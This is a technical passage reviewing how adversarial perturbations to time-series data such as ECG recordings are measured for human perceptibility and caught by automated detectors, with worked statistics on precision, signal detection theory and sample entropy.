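Half of the series in the first example were attacks. If the same detector checks a million series and only 100 are attacks, it catches 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 999,900 clean series, which makes 99,990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 100,080 alarms, or about 0.09%, are for real attacks.

The true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the accuracy are the same as before. But precision has fallen from 0.9 to 0.0009, and F1 from 0.9 to about 0.002. If π is the share of series that are attacks, the share of alarms that are right is

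precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When π is tiny, the false-positive rate dominates. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would add only ten correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one in every 11,000 clean series.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for computer break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be right if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be right.

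Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. A detector with a high true-positive rate may therefore fail to protect anyone if its false alarms lead users to ignore it.

Even a small false-positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares two detectors of attacks on sensor readings, which had false-positive rates of 0.5% and 2.8% in normal operation. If 100 readings in a million were attacked and both detectors caught them all, only about 2% of the first detector's alarms and 0.4% of the second's would be correct.

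The least certain number in these calculations is π. Axelsson assumed his figure, and 100 in a million is also only an illustration, which may be far too low for a system under persistent attack. Reporting precision for several values of π would be more informative than reporting one F1 score from a balanced test.

A possible remedy is to wait for more evidence, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes for computer networks. Each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for the detector in the example. Starting from 100 attacks in a million, one flag raises the probability of an attack to 0.09%, three in a row raise it to about 7%, and five raise it to about 86%. This calculation assumes that a source sends either only attacked series or only clean ones, and that false alarms are independent. The second assumption could easily fail, because a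 patient with an unusual but genuine heartbeat might trigger the detector every time.

### Sensitivity and criterion in human observers

People also differ in how readily they call a series altered. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates this tendency from the ability to tell altered series from unaltered ones. It assumes that each curve looks odd to the observer to some degree, and that the observer answers "altered" when the oddness exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. Attacked series look odder on average, but some unaltered series look odder than some attacked ones.

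Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the two main quantities. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of attacked and clean series, in standard deviations. The response criterion c is the distance of the observer's threshold from the point midway between those averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

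d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its mean, and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a volunteer answers "altered" for 69% of attacked series and 31% of clean ones. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, d′ is about 1 and c is 0. The next table shows how the same volunteer would score with different criteria, with d′ fixed at 1. The last two columns assume a balanced test.

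| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seldom answers "altered") | 31% | 7% | 62% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.69 |
| −1 (often answers "altered") | 93% | 69% | 62% | 0.71 |

A researcher who looked only at hit rates could conclude from the first row that the attack was hard to notice and from the last that it was obvious. The instructions alone might cause such a difference, for instance if they led one group of volunteers to expect most of the curves to be altered and another to expect very few. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and a remedy for that would not help if their sensitivity had declined.

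Fingerprint comparison shows how false-alarm rates can distinguish groups with similar hit rates. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, asked 44 experts and 44 novices whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The hit rate was 77% for experts and 70% for novices, but experts wrongly matched 12% of the pairs from different fingers, while novices wrongly matched 52%. The pooled counts give a d′ of about 1.9 for experts and 0.5 for novices.

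*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), an image study, calls for similar caution. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people 50 images each, 40 adversarially perturbed and 10 clean. People identified more than 80% of the most strongly perturbed images, but someone who answered "perturbed" to a random 80% of all images would have about the same hit rate. Redgrave and Czajka also plot the rate for clean images, but they discuss only the hit rates, which alone can't show how well people distinguished perturbed images from clean ones.

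d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Attacks may well break this condition by making some curves look very odd while leaving others almost unchanged. Plain yes/no answers cannot reveal the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend confidence ratings for checking the spread. Each step on the rating scale acts as a separate threshold, so the ratings also give an ROC curve for a person.

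A perfect score makes d′ infinite, because z(1) = ∞ and z(0) = −∞. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. An observer who makes no mistakes on 10 attacked and 10 clean series then gets a d′ of 3.4, while one who makes no mistakes on 100 of each gets 5.2. Differences between very high values of d′ in small studies may therefore reflect little more than the number of trials.

In a two-alternative task, the observer sees an attacked series and a clean one together and has to pick the attacked one. The observer cannot answer "neither", so the criterion has little effect, although a habit of choosing the left-hand curve can still distort the result. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. For a d′ of 1, this is 76%, compared with at most 69% on a balanced yes/no test. The observer's AUC would also be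 0.76, because AUC is the probability of ranking an attacked series above a clean one.

Scores from the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable. The paired task is also less realistic, because in practice a reader usually has only one recording. It becomes even easier if the clean series is the original version of the attacked one, because the observer can look for differences between the two.

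### Chance and sample size

Guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50% in a two-alternative task or a balanced yes/no test, one in three when people pick the odd series out of three, and one in k when they choose among k classes with no other information. A score is evidence that people notice an attack only if it is higher than guessing would plausibly produce.

Suppose volunteers give 14 correct answers in 20 two-alternative trials, or 70%. The probability of getting at least 14 right by guessing is

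[C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. This one-sided p-value just misses the usual limit of 0.05, so the study has not shown that people do better than chance. But it has not shown that the attack is invisible either. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct answers runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes pure guessing and also very good detection.

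A study this small would usually miss even a substantial ability. Significance at the 0.05 level requires 15 correct answers, and people whose true rate is 70% would reach that number only 42% of the time. With 100 trials, significance requires 59 correct answers, and the same people would almost always reach that number.

To support a claim of invisibility, researchers should decide in advance what level of detection would be negligible, then show that the true level is unlikely to be higher. If they choose 55%, they need about 620 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of ruling out a higher level, even when people are only guessing.

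Bodagh, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *GenECG*, asked healthcare professionals to sort 30 photographs of real electrocardiograms from 30 synthetic images. Accuracy fell from 63.9% in the first round to 53.3% in the third, after the team had improved the images. The team concluded that observers could not distinguish the two kinds. The 95% confidence interval for the third round was 48.6% to 58.1%, which rules out good detection by the average reader but not a slight ability. The average could also be near 50% if a few readers were skilled and many were guessing.

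The number of judgements can overstate the amount of evidence. If 100 volunteers look at the same altered heartbeat, the study has 100 answers about only one example of the attack, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot. Robson and colleagues advise giving each participant as many trials as practical, with equal numbers of the two kinds, and varying or randomly sampling the material between participants. They also recommend a comparison group, which for altered heartbeats could mean testing cardiologists alongside people with no medical training.

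## What people notice in attacked time series

An attacked heartbeat recording can look obviously wrong but still be recognisable as a normal heartbeat. It can also look natural on its own but clearly different beside the original. The results of a human study therefore depend on what researchers ask participants to judge. In some studies, people judged whether a recording was genuine, while in others they chose which of two attacked versions looked more like the original or decided which class a recording belonged to. Researchers have cited all of these answers as evidence that an attack is hard to notice, but only judgements about genuineness test this directly.

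The four studies of time series discussed here all used heart recordings, which suit the purpose because doctors really do read them as curves.

### Picking out the attacked recording

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues showed two clinicians pairs of recordings, an original and its attacked version, and asked which was which. One clinician was a medicine specialist and the other specialised in the heart's electrical activity. The recordings came from a public competition on classifying heart rhythms and lasted from 9 to about 60 seconds. The clinicians judged 100 pairs made with PGD and 100 made with the researchers' own attack, which smooths its changes to the recording by averaging neighbouring values.

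On average, the two clinicians found the attacked recording in 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the smooth pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These scores correspond to d′ values of about 2.3 and 0.4. On the smooth pairs, the cardiac electrophysiologist got 65% right and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get at least 65 right about 0.2% of the time and at least 59 right about 4% of the time. Both clinicians could probably see some difference, though not enough to pick out the attacked recordings reliably. Han and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the smooth versions "indistinguishable" from the originals.

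With the same sensitivity on a balanced set of single recordings, the clinicians would be correct at most 59% of the time for the smooth attack and 88% for PGD. These figures may be too high, because the clinicians were able to compare each attacked recording with its original.

In his undergraduate thesis, Wessell came closer to real conditions by showing one curve at a time. Six medical professionals experienced in reading electrocardiograms saw 206 attacked heartbeats and 13 natural ones, each drawn as a plain black line. They judged whether each was natural or computer generated. They called 43% of the attacked heartbeats natural, compared with only 51% of the natural ones (40 of 78 answers). With so few answers about natural heartbeats, chance could easily explain the eight-point gap.

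The readers showed no clear ability to detect the attacks, but they could not recognise genuine heartbeats either. One of them told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience with plots of a single heartbeat. The wording may also have confused them, because an attacked heartbeat is a genuine recording with a small change added, and a reader who suspected tampering could still reasonably have answered "natural". The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a doctor would notice the same attacks on a familiar display.

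The answers offered to participants can matter as much as the display. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested an attack on images with 28 people, who each saw 20 pairs of an attacked and a clean image. They could pick the left or right image as the attacked one, or answer that both looked clean or both looked attacked. Participants identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for the new attack, compared with 94.5% for an older one.

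This 4.2% is not comparable with the 62% for smooth changes to heart recordings, because Dutta and Zhang's participants could answer "both clean" when unsure, whereas the clinicians had to guess. If the participants had also had to guess on the remaining pairs, they would have scored about 52%. They also saw the new attack mixed with a much more obvious one, which may have made subtle changes seem clean by comparison.

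### Choosing the closer copy

Chen and colleagues recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each trial, a participant saw an original heart recording and two attacked copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The attack had kept a different measure small for each copy: L2 alone, the variance-based smoothness measure alone, or a mixture of the two. Each of the three comparisons used 600 sets of recordings with five votes per set, for 9,000 votes in all.

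The table shows how the five votes split. The last row shows what would happen if everyone voted by tossing a coin.

| First copy against second copy | First wins with 4–5 votes | First wins with 3 votes | Second wins with 3 votes | Second wins with 4–5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against L2 | 58.67% | 22.67% | 8.66% | 10% |
| Mixture against L2 | 65.5% | 18.5% | 8.17% | 7.83% |
| Smoothness against mixture | 31.83% | 27.83% | 24.5% | 15.83% |
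| Coin tosses | 18.75% | 31.25% | 31.25% | 18.75% |

Smoothness beat L2 in 81.34% of sets and beat the mixture in 59.67%. Each set was decided by majority vote, which exaggerates small preferences. If each vote had a 55% chance of going to the smoothness copy, independently of the others, that copy would win about 59% of sets. The split in the table implies that smoothness received between 52% and 61% of the individual votes against the mixture, and between 64% and 78% against L2. People therefore preferred smoothness substantially over L2 but only slightly over the mixture. The mixture did marginally better against L2 than smoothness alone did.

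The votes support the conclusion that the smoothness copies looked more like the original, but not Chen and colleagues' broader conclusion that most people find these copies less perceptible. Participants had to choose a winner even if both copies looked obviously altered, or if neither did. The researchers also used the same attack settings for all three measures instead of matching the size of the changes, so the winning copies may have differed from the losing ones in more than smoothness.

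Such comparisons are still useful for choosing between distance measures, which are also meant to capture how similar two curves look. They cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, because participants did not have to decide whether a recording was genuine.

### Deciding which class it belongs to

Asking people for the class tests whether an attack has left the true class unchanged, so that the classifier's new answer is really wrong.

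Chen and colleagues showed three cardiologists 48 recordings in random order, made up of 12 originals and three attacked copies of each. The cardiologists labelled each recording as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), another abnormal rhythm or noise. All three gave every attacked copy the same class as its original. The only disagreement with the dataset's labels was over an original recording, which one cardiologist labelled as another abnormal rhythm instead of atrial fibrillation.

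This is good evidence that the attacks preserved the class, though it comes from only 12 heartbeat recordings. The cardiologists saw each one in four versions and may have recognised some, which would have made their labels more consistent.

The same result is poor evidence that the attacks were invisible, because the cardiologists did notice changes, which they thought instrument noise might have caused. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the changes were in the valleys of the curve, away from the peaks the cardiologists used to judge the rhythm. The copies that kept L2 small also received perfect scores, although the online participants usually judged them less like the original. One plotted example of these copies has runs of small peaks that the researchers call almost impossible in a heart rhythm. An expert can evidently see an implausible detail and still give the right diagnosis.

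People may notice a change without suspecting an attack. The cardiologists had an innocent explanation for what they saw, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the attack would go unsuspected. That may be right for a doctor who has no reason to expect an attack, but nobody asked these cardiologists about tampering, and a doctor who knew it was possible might interpret the same noise differently.

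Han and colleagues also tested whether their smooth attack preserved the class. They showed the two clinicians 250 pairs, each with an original recording and its attacked version, and asked whether the two recordings belonged to the same class. On average, the clinicians answered yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. The expected answer was always yes, so a clinician who said yes to every pair would have scored 100%. Including some pairs from different classes would have shown how readily the clinicians answered yes.

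The clinicians' answers to the two questions also show that class judgements are a poor measure of detection. They accepted nearly all the smooth versions as belonging to the original class, yet they told attacked series from original ones somewhat better than chance. Han and colleagues suggest that people are robust to small changes because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between beats and the shape of the small wave before each main peak. An attack can leave those features unchanged but add a texture that a careful reader would see.

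Wang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60 seven ECG200 heartbeats attacked with TSFool. Each heartbeat appeared in two plots, one with series from its original class and one with series from the class the classifier now predicted. Volunteers chose the plot where the heartbeat fitted better, without knowing which class was which.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
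| Original class | 20 | 13 | 55 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 31 | 258 |
| Predicted class | 41 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 28 | 164 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 33 |

The original class received 258 of the 455 votes, or 57%. Volunteers mostly agreed with the classifier on the first two heartbeats, where 63% and 74% chose the wrong class. The vote on the seventh heartbeat was almost a tie. Wang and colleagues count five of the seven as successes, but if each heartbeat were equally likely to go either way, at least five would be successes 23% of the time. The number of volunteers does not reduce this uncertainty much, since they all looked at the same seven examples.

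In a second test, the volunteers compared TSFool with PGD. They saw two attacked versions of the same heartbeat, each plotted among series of the original class, and again chose the better fit. TSFool won all seven comparisons, with 396 votes to 45 and 14 neutral answers. However, the volunteers were judging how well a series fitted a class, not whether anyone had tampered with it. A heartbeat with a small artificial kink could fit its class better than a distorted one and still look suspicious.

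Wang and colleagues interpret the votes as support for their Camouflage Coefficient, which averaged 0.63 for TSFool on ECG200 and 0.97 for PGD. But PGD's changes were also about twice as large, with a domain perturbation ratio of 9.22% against TSFool's 4.41%, so the volunteers may have just preferred the smaller change. The Carlini–Wagner attack would have been a better comparison, because its average ratio on ECG200 was also 4.41% while its coefficient was 0.95. A clear preference for TSFool over that attack would have been much stronger evidence that the coefficient measures something people see.

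### Claims based on plots alone

Several claims about visibility rest on example plots that the researchers inspected themselves. In *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022) say that earlier attacks leave spikes and sawtooth patterns and that smoother changes are harder to detect by eye. They support this with visual comparisons but do not test it on independent readers. Gu and colleagues likewise use a plotted heartbeat to argue that their attack, SFAttack, is less perceptible than FGSM.

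Wang and colleagues' human studies did not examine tampering. They judged from their own view of the plot that only TSFool, Carlini–Wagner and the transfer attack were basically imperceptible on one ECG200 heartbeat.

Plots can reveal artefacts that a distance measure misses, and some changes are so large that no study is needed to confirm they are visible. It is harder to show with a plot that a change is invisible. The researchers know which curve is attacked and roughly what to look for, and they choose which example to print. Readers see a curve that may be only a few centimetres wide.

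Wessell's study illustrates how unreliable a single plot can be. In a plot of one ECG200 heartbeat, the version that kept L2 small seemed to him the most similar to the original, though he warned against relying on that plot. His readers called such versions natural 40% of the time, less often than those from any other attack he tested. The differences were not significant, so they don't prove him wrong, but they don't support the ranking he saw in the plot.

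### Smooth changes or fast ones

Researchers disagree mainly about which shape of change people overlook. Pialla and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Han and colleagues favour smooth changes, while Gu and colleagues favour fast oscillation. An attack designed on one theory should look conspicuous according to the other, and the scores support this. Gu and colleagues tested the smooth attack from Pialla and colleagues on heartbeats. Against one classifier, SFAttack had a low-frequency score of 2.41, while the smooth attack and FGSM both scored 5.17, so smoothing brought no improvement by this measure.

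Part of the disagreement may come from one artefact, a square-wave pattern in the perturbation. FGSM moves every point by the full ε, so the perturbation is flat where the gradient keeps the same sign and jumps by 2ε where the sign flips. PGD can produce a similar pattern because many points end up at the ε limit.

Han and colleagues object to these square waves as physiologically implausible, and Gu and colleagues object to them as visible shifts in level. Their remedies remove different parts of the wave. Smoothing rounds off the edges but leaves the flat stretches between them, while removing low frequencies mostly takes away the flat stretches and leaves the edges. The right remedy therefore depends on which part people notice.

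The disagreement extends beyond square waves. The two theories directly contradict each other about the sawtooth that FGSM produces when the gradient's sign flips at nearly every point. Pialla and colleagues consider this pattern easy to see, but it is also a fast oscillation, which Gu and colleagues consider hard to see.

Three changes to a 96-point heartbeat, calculated in the table, could settle the question. All three have an L2 norm of 0.98. The slow wave and the square wave each complete two cycles, and the sawtooth alternates between +0.1 and −0.1.

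| Change | Low-frequency score | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Square wave | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Sawtooth | 0.05 | 3.80 |

Comparing the slow wave with the sawtooth would test the theories against each other, which the square wave cannot do. The table also shows a weakness of roughness as a measure. The square wave's roughness is much closer to the slow wave's than to the sawtooth's, because a square wave has only a few edges. If a few sharp steps are enough to catch someone's attention, an average or total over the whole series will understate how visible they are.

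Tests with people give some support to smoothing. The two clinicians identified 95% of the PGD versions but only 62% of the smooth ones. Han and colleagues averaged over at most 19 neighbouring values, or about 0.06 seconds of recording, so any shift in level lasting much longer than that would have survived the smoothing. If such shifts were very easy to see, the clinicians should have found more of the smooth versions. The online participants' preference for smoothness over L2 also supports smoothing.

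But neither study separates the effect of a change's shape from the effect of its size. Averaging also shrinks a change wherever its neighbouring values have opposite signs, so the clinicians may have missed the smooth versions partly because the changes were smaller. Neither study included an attack that removes low frequencies, so they don't directly compare the two remedies.

The evidence for SFAttack is weaker. Gu and colleagues report that its L2 is about 17.4% smaller than that of the best rival attacks at similar success rates, and that its warping distance and low-frequency score are also lower. A smaller L2 means that the change is smaller, but it isn't evidence that fast changes are harder to see than slow ones. Removing the low frequencies isn't meant to make the change smaller either, since the method then rescales the change to restore its L2.

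SFAttack also concentrates its changes on the short segment that best distinguishes a class and changes the rest of the series only slightly, which probably accounts for much of the reduction in L2. With random segments instead, L2 on heartbeats rose from 13.25 to 15.28. The low-frequency score is low because the attack removes low frequencies, so it cannot show that people overlook what remains. The idea that they do comes largely from research on images, where people see fine texture rather than a line.

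The scale of the plot may explain why both theories seem plausible. Printed electrocardiograms have a standard scale of 25 millimetres per second, which Bodagh and colleagues used for their synthetic images. The competition recordings contain 300 values per second, so each millimetre holds 12 values and a fast oscillation would look like a slightly thicker line. But if someone draws a 96-point heartbeat 15 centimetres wide, neighbouring values are 1.6 millimetres apart and the same oscillation would appear as separate teeth. Fast changes could therefore be well hidden on a clinical printout but obvious in the kind of figure that papers on the UCR archive usually print.

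What people notice may also depend on the original recording. Heart recordings often contain slow drift and hum from the mains supply, which devices routinely filter out. A doctor who sees either might well blame the equipment. Sharp steps at regular heights probably have fewer familiar explanations, but nobody has tested this.

### Designing a better test

Bodagh and colleagues did not test attacks, but their study design is a useful model. They simulated photographs of paper printouts using real patients' heart signals, so only the images were artificial. Healthcare professionals viewed real and synthetic images one at a time, with no time limit and without knowing how many were real. Each person took part in only one of the three rounds, so nobody could learn from an earlier version.

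The participants' final accuracy was 53.3%. They also rated their confidence in the last two rounds, and the area under the ROC curve based on these ratings was 0.48, so confident answers were no more reliable than hesitant ones. The participants hardly agreed with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.049. If some images had contained an obvious flaw, most participants should have picked out the same ones. One weakness is that everyone saw the images in the same order, so practice or tiredness would have affected the same images each time.

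The most important further control in a study of attacks is a set of unattacked recordings with ordinary noise. A reader who calls every noisy recording "attacked" will catch many attacks but will also reject many genuine recordings. Comparing attacked recordings only with very clean ones would hide this problem. The noise should come from real equipment where possible, and some of it should be about as large as the adversarial changes.

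The attacks also need to be comparable. Wessell sensibly chose mostly versions with success rates between 90% and 95%, because an attack that already succeeds every time can keep making larger changes without succeeding more often. To test the dispute about shape, researchers would also have to match the size of the changes or compare the attacks across a range of sizes. Otherwise, an apparent preference for smooth changes might again be a preference for small ones.

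Suppose researchers prepare 160 genuine recordings in four versions: unaltered, with ordinary noise, with a slow adversarial change and with a fast one. Each reader sees every recording once, 40 in each version, so half of the recordings they see are attacked. Readers are split into four groups, and each group sees a different version of any given recording. Nobody can recognise a recording from an earlier trial, and differences between recordings affect all four versions equally. With five readers per group, the study would produce 800 judgements for each version, spread over 160 recordings. The analysis should allow for differences between readers and between recordings instead of treating all 800 judgements as independent.

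Asking about tampering makes people look for it, so readers could first label the class of some recordings and write down anything unusual, without any mention of attacks. This would show what they notice in ordinary work and how they explain it. The researchers would then tell them about possible tampering and ask them to judge a new set of recordings and rate their confidence. If readers miss a change in the first part but catch it in the second, a warning could help them find it.

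Training could also help readers detect attacks. A final part of the study might show them labelled examples of each attack and then test them on new ones. Clinicians who have never seen an adversarial change may miss a pattern that they would easily recognise after ten examples. An attack that fools only untrained readers would be a much smaller problem for a hospital that trains its staff.

The readers and the display should match the intended use. For heart recordings, this means cardiologists or other clinicians looking at several beats at the usual scale. Many UCR datasets have no obvious audience. For example, it is unclear who, if anyone, would look at the light spectrum of a coffee sample before accepting the classifier's answer. Volunteers could say whether the curve looks odd, but their answers would not show that anyone would catch the attack in practice.

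## Automated detectors and what they catch

Like a human reader, a detector placed before a classifier cannot compare the incoming series with the original. Some researchers train the detector only on clean series and have it flag whatever looks unusual. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but the detector may also reject rare genuine recordings. Others also train it on attacked series, which tends to make it better at catching those attacks but leaves its performance on other attacks uncertain.

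### Sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on clean series only. FGSM and BIM tend to make a series more irregular, so the detector computes a few measures of each series' irregularity and checks whether they are typical of clean data.

One of the numbers is sample entropy, which measures how often stretches of a series that look alike go on looking alike. Two stretches of w points match if every pair of corresponding points differs by less than r, which is usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation. The formula is

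SE(w, r) = −log(A / B)

where B is the number of matching pairs of stretches with w points, and A is the number that match when each stretch has w + 1 points. A perfectly repetitive series has a sample entropy of 0.

For example, the series −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 has a standard deviation of 1, so r is 0.2. With w = 2, the stretches starting at the first six points are three copies of (−1, 1) and three of (1, −1). Each group contains three matching pairs, so B is 6. All six pairs still match when the stretches grow to three points, so A is also 6 and the sample entropy is −log(6/6) = 0.

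Suppose an attack lowers the fifth point from −1 to −1.3, which is more than r away from the other low points. Only two pairs of two-point stretches still match, and only one of those pairs still matches when both stretches are extended to three points. The sample entropy rises to −log(1/2), or about 0.69.

The 2020 detector's features were unusable on 13 of the 85 datasets its designers tried. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) reports this failure but doesn't give the cause. The cause may be that no three-point stretches matched, in which case the formula would have required the logarithm of zero.

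Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far the running total of a series strays from straight lines. It first subtracts the mean x̄ and adds up the values:

yₜ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₜ − x̄)

It then cuts y into windows of w points, fits a straight line ŷ to each window, and calculates the typical distance from those lines:

F(w) = √[(1/n) Σₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]

In the example, F(4) is 0.45 both before and after the attack. The altered point is the first in the second window, so it lowers the running total by the same amount throughout that window, and the fitted line moves down with it. Sample entropy detects this change, but the fluctuation measure does not. The reverse can also happen, so it helps to use both measures and several window sizes.

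A support vector machine (SVM) then decides whether the numbers look normal. In general, an SVM learns a boundary between groups of examples. The one-class version used here sees only clean examples and draws a boundary around most of them. If z stands for the features of a new series and zᵢ for those of a clean training series, the detector flags the new series when

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) < ρ

Each term is large when the new series resembles a particular clean one. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ, and γ controls how fast each term shrinks as the distance between the two series grows.

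Abdu-Aguye and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 97%. They set the SVM to leave about a tenth of the clean training series outside its boundary. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of new clean series, it can score at most 95% on a balanced test, even if it catches every attack. They also ran a test with two attacked series for every clean one, where the maximum would be 96.7% and flagging every series would score 66.7%. The 97% may therefore come from that easier test.

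### A wider test on 55 datasets

In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the same two measures on 55 UCR datasets. On each dataset, they attacked a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory). They used FGSM, BIM and their own trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA), all with ε = 0.1. TIA accounts for the series' local trend and concentrates its changes on short intervals.

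Kim and colleagues calculated the measures for each series with windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, then trained SVMs to separate clean series from attacked ones. Their "detection rate" is the accuracy of this separation, where 0.5 is chance.

| Network attacked | FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
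| Average | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

One passage of the paper gives averages of 0.83 for FGSM and 0.79 for BIM, but the detailed results support the higher figures in the table. On a balanced test, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is twice the accuracy minus one, which comes to about 74 percentage points for FGSM, 64 for BIM and 24 for TIA. With a false-positive rate of 10%, for example, the SVMs would catch about 84%, 74% and 34% of the attacks, respectively.

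Kim and colleagues attribute their improvement on the 2020 detection rates to using several window sizes. That may be part of the reason, but their SVMs also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of attacks, whereas the 2020 detector was trained without attacks. A real defender may not have such examples.

They do not specify which attacks each SVM was trained on in this test, so TIA's score of 0.62 is hard to interpret. If the SVMs were trained only on FGSM and BIM, the low score means that TIA doesn't resemble those two attacks, and a detector trained on TIA might do much better. If the SVMs were trained on TIA, the two measures are of little use for detecting it.

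The results don't show whether Kim and colleagues tested one SVM on every attack or trained a separate SVM for each. On Wafer, a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, SVM detection scored 1.00 against FGSM and 0.50 against TIA when the target was the fully connected network. A single SVM would get these scores if it recognised FGSM perfectly but missed every TIA series. Separate SVMs would also get them if the one trained on TIA failed to learn any difference between TIA series and clean ones. In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues trained SVMs on all three attacks together, but they report how many attacks succeeded with this defence in place, not how accurate the SVMs were.

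Results for one series suggest that more training might not help the SVM much. The clean version had a sample entropy of 0.08 and a fluctuation of 0.08. BIM raised these to 0.30 and 0.11, while TIA left both unchanged to two decimal places. No SVM can separate groups with the same features, although a different detector might still detect the change.

The same series shows why changing only a few points isn't enough to avoid detection. SparseFool, which changes as few points as possible but doesn't limit the size of each change, altered four points. Sample entropy stayed at 0.08, but the fluctuation rose to 0.12, more than under BIM. On the five datasets where Kim and colleagues tried SparseFool, its average detection rate was 0.89, compared with 0.92 for BIM.

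Each of TIA's two main features lowers the detection rate on its own. Against the convolutional network, BIM had a detection rate of 0.81. Accounting for the local trend reduced this to 0.69, and limiting the attack to certain intervals reduced it to 0.65. TIA does both and had a rate of 0.64. The detection measures therefore seem to respond mostly to disturbance spread over the whole series, especially over its quiet parts.

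### Why smooth data expose an attack

The averages hide very large differences between datasets. The next table averages the detection rates over the three networks.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| GunPoint | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ECG200 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| ShapeletSim | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| PigArtPressure | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The detector is almost perfect on OliveOil, which contains light spectra of olive oils, and almost useless on PigArtPressure, which contains blood pressure recordings from pigs. On ECG200, even ordinary FGSM is hard to detect with these measures.

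A spectrum is usually a smooth curve, so neighbouring values differ very little and many stretches match. An attack with ε = 0.1 can change the difference between two points by up to 0.2, which equals the tolerance r in a series with a standard deviation of one. The attack can therefore break many matches. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in the series they plotted. BIM increased their measure of local variation more than fivefold at almost every point where the original was nearly flat, and by less where the original already varied a lot.

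Irregular data have fewer matches for a perturbation to break. Normally distributed random noise, for example, has a sample entropy of about 2.2 at any strength, because the matching tolerance r grows with the standard deviation. Adding weaker noise of the same kind therefore doesn't change the entropy. ShapeletSim is close to this extreme because it consists of short shapes hidden in simulated random noise, and the detector does little better than chance on it.

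Variety among the clean series can also hide an attack. An attacked series with a sample entropy of 0.30 stands out if every clean series in the dataset is near 0.08, but not if the clean series range from 0.05 to 0.60, even if the attack has changed it a great deal. The entropy estimate is also noisy for a heartbeat with only 96 points, because it contains few stretches to compare.

Irregularity is a less certain explanation for the result on PigArtPressure. This is one of the datasets added to the archive in 2018, which can contain raw values. If Kim and colleagues did not rescale it, a change of 0.1 may have been tiny compared with the pressure's natural variation. The entropy of each clean dataset, and the size of the attack relative to the dataset's standard deviation, would help to separate these explanations.

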